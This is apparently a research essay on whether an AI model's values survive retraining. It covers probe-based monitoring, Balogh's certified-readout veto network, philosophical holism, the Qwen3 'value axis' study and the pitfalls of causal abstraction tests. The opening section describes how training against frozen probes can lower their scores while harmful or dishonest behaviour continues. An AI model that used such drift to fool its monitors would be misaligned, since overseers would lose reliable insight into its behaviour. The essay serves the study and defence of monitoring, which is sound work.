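A fixed direction can be more misleading if training pushes against it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to lower the scores that probes for harmful or dishonest answers gave to their activations. A probe frozen during this training can become unreliable as the model's representations drift, so its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. When the researchers kept refitting the probes to the changing model, the probes remained a useful training signal.

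A penalty on movement is probably less exposed to this problem, since it does not reward the model for moving away from the probe. But any later check that relies only on the original direction has the same weakness. Refitting the probe avoids it but requires labelled examples of what the probe should detect.

### Keeping the judgment and letting the feature move

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) builds a protection method around such examples. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts toward people, and Balogh asks how a network could learn to care and keep caring as it learns other things. In a small simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned, and the network must serve each request within two steps. It can also earn a reward by working on its own task. A "mother" network teaches it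 which actions are acceptable and is then removed.

The network's judgment acts as a veto, so any action it rules out is unavailable, however large the reward. Balogh shows why a fixed penalty would be weaker. If serving someone has a reward of 3 and harm has a penalty of 100, harm becomes the better choice once the reward for the network's own task exceeds 103.

After the mother leaves, further training may change the hidden state on which the judgment depends. Balogh protects a list of examples, each a situation and a possible action $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is +1 if the action is permitted and −1 if not. The vector $\boldsymbol{\phi}(x_i)$ is the hidden state with a 1 appended, and the readout $\mathbf{v}$ permits an action when $\mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(x_i)\ge 0$. Each learning step then works as follows:

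1. Apply the proposed change to the hidden layer.
2. Find the smallest readout that makes every listed judgment correct by a margin $m$, so that $y_i\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(x_i)\ge m$ for every $i$.
3. If the length of that readout is at most a fixed bound $B$, keep the new hidden layer and the new readout.
4. Otherwise try half the change, then a quarter, down to a fixed minimum. If no size works, keep the old parameters.

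If two hidden states move closer together, the readout needs larger weights to tell them apart, and a small disturbance could then reverse the judgment. With the bound, a disturbance of the hidden state must have size at least $m/B$ to reverse the judgment.

Suppose the hidden state $h$ is 1 for a permitted action and −1 for a forbidden one, and the readout computes $wh+b$. With $m=0.5$, the smallest readout that works has $w=0.5$ and $b=0$. Let $B$ be 0.75, which is 1.5 times the length of that readout, the same ratio Balogh used.

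- **The whole step passes.** A change that swaps the two states needs only $w=-0.5$. The feature now points the opposite way, but both judgments hold, just as a matching change of readout preserved the choices of the rotated small network.
- **A smaller step passes.** A change from the original states to 0.4 and −0.4 would need $w=1.25$, which is over the bound. Half the change gives 0.7 and −0.7, where $w=0.71$ is enough.
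- **No step passes.** The next change would move the states from there to 0.1 and −0.1. Half, a quarter and an eighth of it would need $w$ to be 1.25, 0.91 and 0.80. If an eighth is the minimum, the network keeps its old parameters.

Balogh proves that a suitable readout exists exactly when $B\rho\ge m$, where $\rho$ is the distance from zero to the nearest weighted average of the vectors $y_i\boldsymbol{\phi}(x_i)$. In the example, $\rho$ is each state's distance from zero, so a suitable readout exists only if both states stay at least 0.67 from zero.

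### What happened in the experiments

Balogh tested the rule on 48 judgments, 27 about water and 21 about a second world in which the network has to answer people without saying a harmful word. While the network learned another task, the training deliberately pushed the hidden states for the harmless and harmful words together. Over 120 proposed steps from each of three random starts, the protected networks kept every judgment, and their error on the other task fell from 0.21–0.25 to 0.03–0.05.

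The three networks without the repaired readout got as many as 18, 6 and 4 of the judgments wrong during the same training. By the end, one of them vetoed every available action in 126 of 162 situations, another did so in 18, and the third permitted 18 harmful utterances. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials.

Balogh tested a second method that comes closer to holding the feature in place. It kept the original readout and adjusted each proposed change so that the old readout would still work. It also preserved every judgment and caused no avoidable harm, but it rejected 108 to 112 of the 120 steps and did little to bring the two words' states together. Repairing the readout instead led to 72 rejections in one run. Letting the readout follow the feature therefore gave the network more room to learn without making it safer. The training objective deliberately conflicted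 with the judgments, so ordinary training would probably lead to fewer rejections under either method.

### What the list covers

In Balogh's world, people decide what counts as harm, and an exact model of that world computes which actions minimize future harm. Looking ahead matters because an action can harm nobody immediately and still lead to harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, an agent that works on its own task leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it. When Balogh replaced the look-ahead with a rule that considered only immediate harm, there were 18 avoidable failures in 162 trials, and a protected list built from that rule would have preserved the mistake.

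A fixed code also sorts every combination of situation and action into one of the 27 water roles, using facts such as whether someone needs help and how much time is left. The network receives only the role, so two cases with the same role always have the same hidden state. A list of 27 judgments therefore covers a world with any number of people, if the code captures every difference that matters.

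Balogh built two extensions in which preserving the old judgments does not keep the network's actions safe. In one, two people can ask for water at once, but the code registers only one of them. With two steps left, the network can safely spend one on its own task if one person has asked, but if two have asked, someone goes without. In a world of four people, the old judgments permitted 96 unsafe combinations of situation and action. In the other extension, where the supply of water was limited, they permitted 24. Checking the list would not have revealed either problem, because every listed judgment still came out as before.

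### What each approach can guarantee

| | Holding the feature in place | Keeping the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None on behaviour: a penalty makes movement costly but does not prevent it | Every listed judgment holds after every accepted step |
| Needed beforehand | A direction or set of directions, and the layers to protect | A complete list of cases, with the correct judgment for each |
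| Unnoticed failure | The feature is intact, but something outweighs it or later layers stop using it | The list passes, but a new situation falls outside it or shares a code with a different one |

Both approaches also preserve faults. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2 failed to refuse 18.9% of harmful prompts, so a penalty tied to that model at best keeps a rather weak disposition to refuse, much as output matching did with Mistral. Balogh points out that a certified readout preserves wrong judgments as faithfully as right ones.

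The guarantee on judgments is stronger partly because Balogh built the link from judgment to action into the system. A language model has no such veto, so refitting a readout on its activations would show only that harm can still be read from them, which was also true of models that complied with nearly every harmful request. To apply the method to a language model, engineers would have to make its actions depend on the readout and protect both the update rule and the veto from later training. Balogh has no general result showing that a network able to remove these safeguards would keep them.

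Keeping the judgments is the better choice for a system with a narrow job whose possible situations people can list, because it tests what the value is supposed to do. Holding the feature in place is easier for a general chatbot, since a few hundred contrasting prompts are enough to find a direction. This method should come with fresh tests of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a low penalty is no evidence of how the chatbot will respond to either. Balogh could find the gaps in the list by computing the correct action for every situation in the larger world. Nobody can do that for open-ended conversation, so tests of a chatbot can only sample the situations it will meet.

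## How much of the network belongs to a value's role

Balogh listed in advance what the value had to do. Without such a list, anyone who applies the causal-role criterion has to decide which of a state's causes and effects belong to its role. If they all do, no value survives any training, but if very few do, almost any state would count as the old value.

Holism is the view that all of a state's causal connections belong to its role. Ned Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* shows how easily one can arrive at it. Suppose your pains make you say "darn" and mine make me say "damn". The difference can matter mentally, since a person may have a policy of saying one and not the other, so a theory of the whole mind has to include it. Our pains then have different effects and count as different states. The same follows for our desires to avoid pain, for the beliefs that interact with those desires,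 and eventually for all our mental states.

The same reasoning applies to one mind at two times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* points out that holism threatens to remove the distinction between changing a belief and changing a meaning, so that learning how many elephants live in the Seattle Zoo would change what one means by "elephant". A model learns facts in almost every round of training. If each new fact altered the role of every state, a model that learned the name of a new prime minister would no longer have the same aversion to harm.

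### Defining states together

Philosophers were drawn toward holism because beliefs and desires are hard to define separately. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's account, which defines each in terms of the other. On his account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true.

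David Lewis escaped the circle with a technique from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One writes down a theory that mentions all the states, then replaces each mental term with a variable. Take a tiny theory of a model that handles customer records. Reading a blank consent form causes the belief that the customer has not consented, and this belief, together with a concern for privacy, causes the model to withhold the customer's data. If $T$ is the theory, its Ramsey sentence is

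$$\exists x\,\exists y\;T(x,y).$$

There are two states, $x$ and $y$, such that reading a blank form causes $x$, and $x$ and $y$ together cause the model to withhold the data. The concern for privacy is whatever state fills the role of $y$. The definition uses only forms, data and causes, so it is not circular, and it specifies the roles of both states together.

The definition becomes more holistic as more goes into $T$. Lewis used common-sense platitudes about the mind, which leave out most of what happens in a brain. If $T$ included everything a network does, no state of another network could fill the same role as one of its states, and neither could a state of the same network a day later.

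Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore objected in 1992 that such fine-grained states would make psychological laws impossible. For example, "the belief that one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenalin" cannot be a general law if no two people share that belief. Block replies that a law can cover all goals without naming any. One such law is that people who want a goal and believe an action is necessary for it will try to perform the action. This can be true even if no two people have exactly the same goal. But Block concedes that any particular holistic state will be rare and brief, like the complete contents of a computer's memory. This matters here because we cannot use a law about all goals to determine whether a network still has the goal we care about.

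### Ways to limit the role

One reply is to count only some of the links. It is hard to say which, since many philosophers doubt that there is a principled line between the inferences that give a word its meaning and those that merely reflect beliefs about the world. Block points out that the lack of such a line doesn't force us to count either every link or none. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make someone bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. The choice is easier for values than for word meanings, because we usually know which decisions we want a value to govern.

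Lewis suggested that a state need only fit *most* of its role. If three links define the role, any two are enough. Block notes that this raises the risk of more than one state qualifying. With ten links and a threshold of six, two states could both qualify while sharing only two links.

Others, including Block, replace "same" with degrees of similarity, so a retrained model could have a value 90% like the old one. Fodor and LePore object that similarity presupposes identity, because to say that two states share nine of ten links, we have to recognise the same link in both. If a link runs to a belief, and that belief is defined by all its own links, then any training makes it a different belief, and the two states share no links.

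This is a serious problem for a theory of meaning, but a smaller one for tests of a network. Some links end outside the network, in the text of prompts and answers, which a researcher can keep exactly the same before and after retraining and use as fixed points for measuring similarity. The similarity score still needs to weight tests by importance, because a model that fails one test in ten may have failed the one that matters most.

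A third reply defines a value's role by its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes theories by Ruth Millikan and David Papineau on which a desire is a state whose function is to produce certain actions, whether or not it succeeds. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a selective process that can give a network's states functions. Safety training might then give a state the function of producing refusals, and the state would keep that function even when something stopped it from working. But retraining is also a selective process. If it strengthens the state because the state helps to produce polite apologies, the state seems to acquire a new function, and the theory needs a rule for when it loses the old one.

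Holism may also be less destructive than it looks. Henry Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, separates the claim that all of a person's beliefs help determine what each one means from the claim that changing any belief changes every meaning. Every vote helps determine who wins an election, but changing one vote rarely changes the winner. All of a network's weights may likewise help determine whether it protects privacy, although most small changes to them make no difference. This seems the best position for values, but we still need a way to find out which changes do make a difference.

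### One customer consents

Suppose a model protects customers' data in ten test situations. After retraining, it protects the data in nine and shares it in the tenth, where the customer has consented. The model may have learned about the consent, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the value is weaker.

A simple rule shows how to tell these apart. Let $b$ be the benefit of sharing, $w$ the weight that the model gives to privacy, and $p$ the probability it assigns to the customer having consented. The model withholds the data when

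$$w(1-p) > b.$$

Suppose the benefit is 2 in the tenth situation and 1 in the others, and the original model has $w=3$ and $p=0.1$ in all ten. The left side is then 2.7, so the model withholds the data every time. Retraining could have changed the tenth choice and left the other nine the same, either by raising $p$ to 0.95 in the tenth situation or by lowering $w$ to 2 in all ten.

A researcher can separate the two by holding beliefs equal, for example by stating in the prompt that the tenth customer has not consented. In the last column, we assume that this brings $p$ back to 0.1.

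| | $w$ | $p$ for tenth customer | Choice | Choice when told there is no consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 | 0.1 | Withhold | Withhold |
| Learned of the consent | 3 | 0.95 | Share | Withhold |
| Cares less about privacy | 2 | 0.1 | Share | Share |

The reverse test is to tell the original model that the customer has consented. If it then shares the data, the retrained model is only doing what the original would have done with the same information. The value has persisted, and one of the beliefs used to apply it has changed.

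The method requires knowing $p$, the probability the model assigns to consent, because the model's choices reveal only the product $w(1-p)$. A model with $w=6$ and $p=0.55$ also scores 2.7, although its weight on privacy is twice as large and it treats consent as fairly likely. Measuring $p$ separately would help, for example by having the model fill in a register of who has consented, a task where the weight on privacy should not matter.

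Even that test can fail when the same examples taught the belief and the value. Suppose the model is fine-tuned on transcripts in which an assistant shares the tenth customer's data without comment. It could learn that this customer consented, that this customer's privacy matters less, or merely to share data in this case. The transcripts fit all three equally well, so there may be no definite answer about what changed. Training can also alter the concepts that the test relies on. If a retrained model treats silence as consent, it may have acquired a mistaken belief about what consent is or a weaker concern for privacy, and the two are hard to tell apart. Such mixtures occur in practice. The documents that taught Nutter and colleagues' models concern for animals also made some of the models more likely to treat fictional things as real.

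### Desire as action and desire as learning

We have assumed so far that the links that matter run from a value to a choice. Michael Smith defends a theory of desire of this kind, in which desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach the most widely held. Dennis Stampe objects with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault. Nerves may dispose the player to serve in exactly that way, even though the player does not want to double fault. Similarly, a language model whose prompt describes it as prone to leaking data might leak data because that is a likely continuation of the text.

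Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes theories of desire by whether they treat action, pleasure or reward-based learning as essential to it. On his own view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, and desires normally lead to action but don't have to. His evidence is that a single brain structure, the dopamine-releasing reward system, underlies desire's various effects. His view implies that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, which many people find hard to believe.

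It is unclear where such a desire would be in a language model, since a separate reward model supplies the rewards and learning stops when training ends. On Schroeder's theory, a finished assistant may have no desires at all, and the assistant together with its reward model is the better candidate for having them.

The two theories can then give different answers about whether a desire survives retraining. Suppose an assistant protects privacy, and a developer fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts until it shares data freely. The developer keeps the old reward model, which still gives low scores to sharing. By the action theory, the desire to protect privacy is gone. By the learning theory, the assistant and reward model together still have it, and another round of reinforcement learning would probably push the assistant back toward protecting data. If the developer instead leaves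 the assistant unchanged and replaces the reward model with one whose scores don't depend on privacy, the desire survives by the action theory but not by the learning theory.

If a value is a disposition to favour some outcomes, the action theory is the better account. The source of reward can help create or preserve such a disposition, so it is a good guide to the effects of further training but a poor one to the model's current choices.

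### An axis for being on the right track

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, June 2026) provides a real case in which training changed the causes of an internal state but apparently not its effects. The paper looks for a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. It calls this direction "value" because in reinforcement learning the value of a state is the reward expected from there on. Value in this sense is closer to a belief about success than to a disposition to favour some outcome.

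To find the direction, they generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In the first paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule, they took the average activation after the point where the paragraph satisfied the rule and subtracted the average before it. On conversations with 25 new rules, the direction distinguished the two parts of the paragraph with an AUC above 0.95.

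On competition mathematics problems, steering the model along the axis toward high value made it more likely to write that its partial solution would turn out right, and less likely to write phrases such as "Wait" and change course. Steering toward low value did the opposite. On coding problems, steering toward high value led to shorter programs with fewer comments.

Jiang and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The copies' rate of choosing their word rose from 27% to 88%. The share of trials in which the axis was most active on the preferred word also rose, from 21% to 36.2%, although the training had not targeted the axis. In ordinary sentences, the axis's activity rose about 25 times as much for the preferred word as for control words.

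The new trigger also affected how the copies wrote code. When Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of them to use their preferred word in variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model had when steered toward high value. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. This suggests that the axis kept its old effects, but the evidence is indirect because the steering experiments were on the original model.

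Whether the axis kept its role depends on how we describe that role. If the role is a list of specific triggers, then it has changed. But we could instead describe it with the kind of law Block recommends: for any goal, the state rises when the model seems to be achieving that goal, and makes the model more likely to continue. The axis would still satisfy that law after training, and the new trigger would reflect a change in the model's goals. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is different, because we have no reason to expect a feature that represents villains to become active when the model gives its own advice.

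The coding result is awkward for this reading. Naming a variable "grapefruit" does nothing to make a program correct, so the rise is a mistake if the state estimates success at coding. But we can call it a mistake only if the role leaves out some of the state's causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. If everything that triggers a state belonged to its role, the state could never misrepresent anything, which is a further reason to reject holism about roles.

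The axis also does not drive the choice of word. When Jiang and colleagues increased it on the preferred word in the user's list, the original model did not choose that word more often. They built a second direction by comparing paragraphs written after the first positive feedback with ones written before it, and steering along this direction raised the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The second direction is therefore more likely than the axis to carry something like a preference.

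These results come mostly from one model with eight billion weights, and the axis may partly reflect quirks of the guessing game. Still, steering tests alone would have missed the new trigger.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

The formal method for testing whether a network contains a state with a given role is called causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple causal model and checks whether the network responds to interventions as the simple model does. For the customer records, the simple model could have one internal variable, $c$, which is 1 if the customer has consented and 0 if not, and share the data only when $c=1$. The test then works as follows:

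1. Take a base prompt, in which the customer has not consented, and a source prompt, in which the customer has.
2. Run the simple model on the base prompt, but set $c$ to its value for the source prompt. The simple model now shares the data.
3. Run the network on the base prompt, but replace the part of its activation that supposedly carries $c$ with the same part from the source prompt.
4. Compare the two answers, and repeat for many pairs of prompts. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

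This is activation patching with a prediction attached. Since networks seldom keep a variable in one neuron, the researcher first applies a reversible function $\phi$, the alignment map, which re-expresses an activation as the variable and everything else, $\phi(\mathbf{h})=(c,\mathbf{r})$. The patched activation is

$$\mathbf{h}'=\phi^{-1}(c_{\text{source}},\,\mathbf{r}_{\text{base}}).$$

Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, which fits the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, the test is trivial because, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activation, and that at every layer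 some activation leads to each possible answer.

This is because each activation belongs to only one input, so the map $\phi$ can in effect look up the input, calculate what the simple model would do, and store the result as $c$. When the researcher swaps $c$, the reverse map selects an activation that makes the network give the required answer, even if no state in the network represents consent.

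This also happens in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues gave language models sentences in which one of two people gives the other something, and asked for the recipient's name. With a flexible enough alignment map, they matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to trained models that were too small to do the task.

If any internal state could count, a role test could never show that a retrained model had lost a value. A researcher could match "protects data unless the customer consents" to states in the original model, the retrained one and a network that had learned nothing. A role test, like Lewis's theory, must therefore limit which internal states can count.

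Any limit on which maps are allowed assumes something about how networks store information. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences in a form that no linear map can separate, so a researcher who allows only rotations could miss a value that is present. They accept that an arbitrary map establishes implementation in a thin sense, but deny that it explains much. A good explanation should predict what a system will do on new inputs and after further learning, and a map that ignores how the system works is unlikely to do so. Prediction is also a practical check on a map, because the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work on unseen inputs.

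Allowing only linear maps does not solve the whole problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a small language model for a deliberately absurd rule under which sentences about men take singular verbs and sentences about women take plural ones. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a "feature" that seemed to implement this rule. The map had combined a direction that separates the prompts with an unrelated direction that changes the answer.

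Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt mentions consent and −1 if it doesn't, and no later layer uses it. The model shares data exactly when the second number is above zero, but that number is always −0.5, so the model withholds data from everyone. If we treat the direction (1, 1) as representing consent and copy its component from a consent prompt, (1, −0.5), into a no-consent prompt, (−1, −0.5), the result is (0, 0.5), and the model shares the data. The swap makes consent look like a cause of sharing, although consent has no effect on the model's normal behavior.

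Removing a supposed feature during normal operation can reveal that its apparent role is an illusion. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a two-dimensional feature in it that seemed to handle carrying the one. Without those two dimensions, accuracy was still 98.8%. This strongly suggests that the model does not normally use them, though a backup pathway could have taken over.

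Someone testing whether a value has survived should therefore choose the kind of map before looking at the retrained model, and test the resulting map on prompts that were not used to find it. They should also run the same search on a network with random weights and on a model that never learned the value. If the search succeeds on either, its success on the retrained model is no evidence that the value survived.

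### Goals as descriptions

These precautions assume there is a fact about which value a network has. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt there is such a fact about goals. They examine a definition under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. They argue that this measures how well an observer's formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measure of the system itself.

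Their examples use mice in a maze. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so we cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. If there are two mice and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and what the other mouse should do depends on which is true. An observer who models each mouse separately will miss this. Looking inside a mouse does not settle whether it has a goal either, because someone still has to decide which internal states count as examples of having one.

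Some philosophers would not see this as a problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the interpretationism of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, which holds that having beliefs and desires is simply a matter of behaving in a way that an interpreter can make sense of as rational. But the behaviour has to be stable enough to interpret, and Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence for such stability inconclusive for the language models of 2024.

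The worry applies to retraining in the customer records example. "Never shares a customer's data" fits the original model's choices in all ten situations and the retrained model's in nine. "Never shares a customer's data without consent" fits both models' choices in all ten. Whether the value weakened or persisted therefore depends on the description, and we can't use the original model's choices to decide between the two, because that model had no information that anyone had consented.

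We can resolve some of this uncertainty by testing the original model. If we tell it that a customer has consented and it shares the data, the second description was already right before retraining. The observer's choice matters when several descriptions fit everything the original model does, including its responses to hypothetical cases and to interventions on its internal states. Even then, whether the retrained model still fits a given description is a matter of fact. Researchers should therefore write the description down before retraining, because afterwards it is easy to find one that makes the value seem to have survived.
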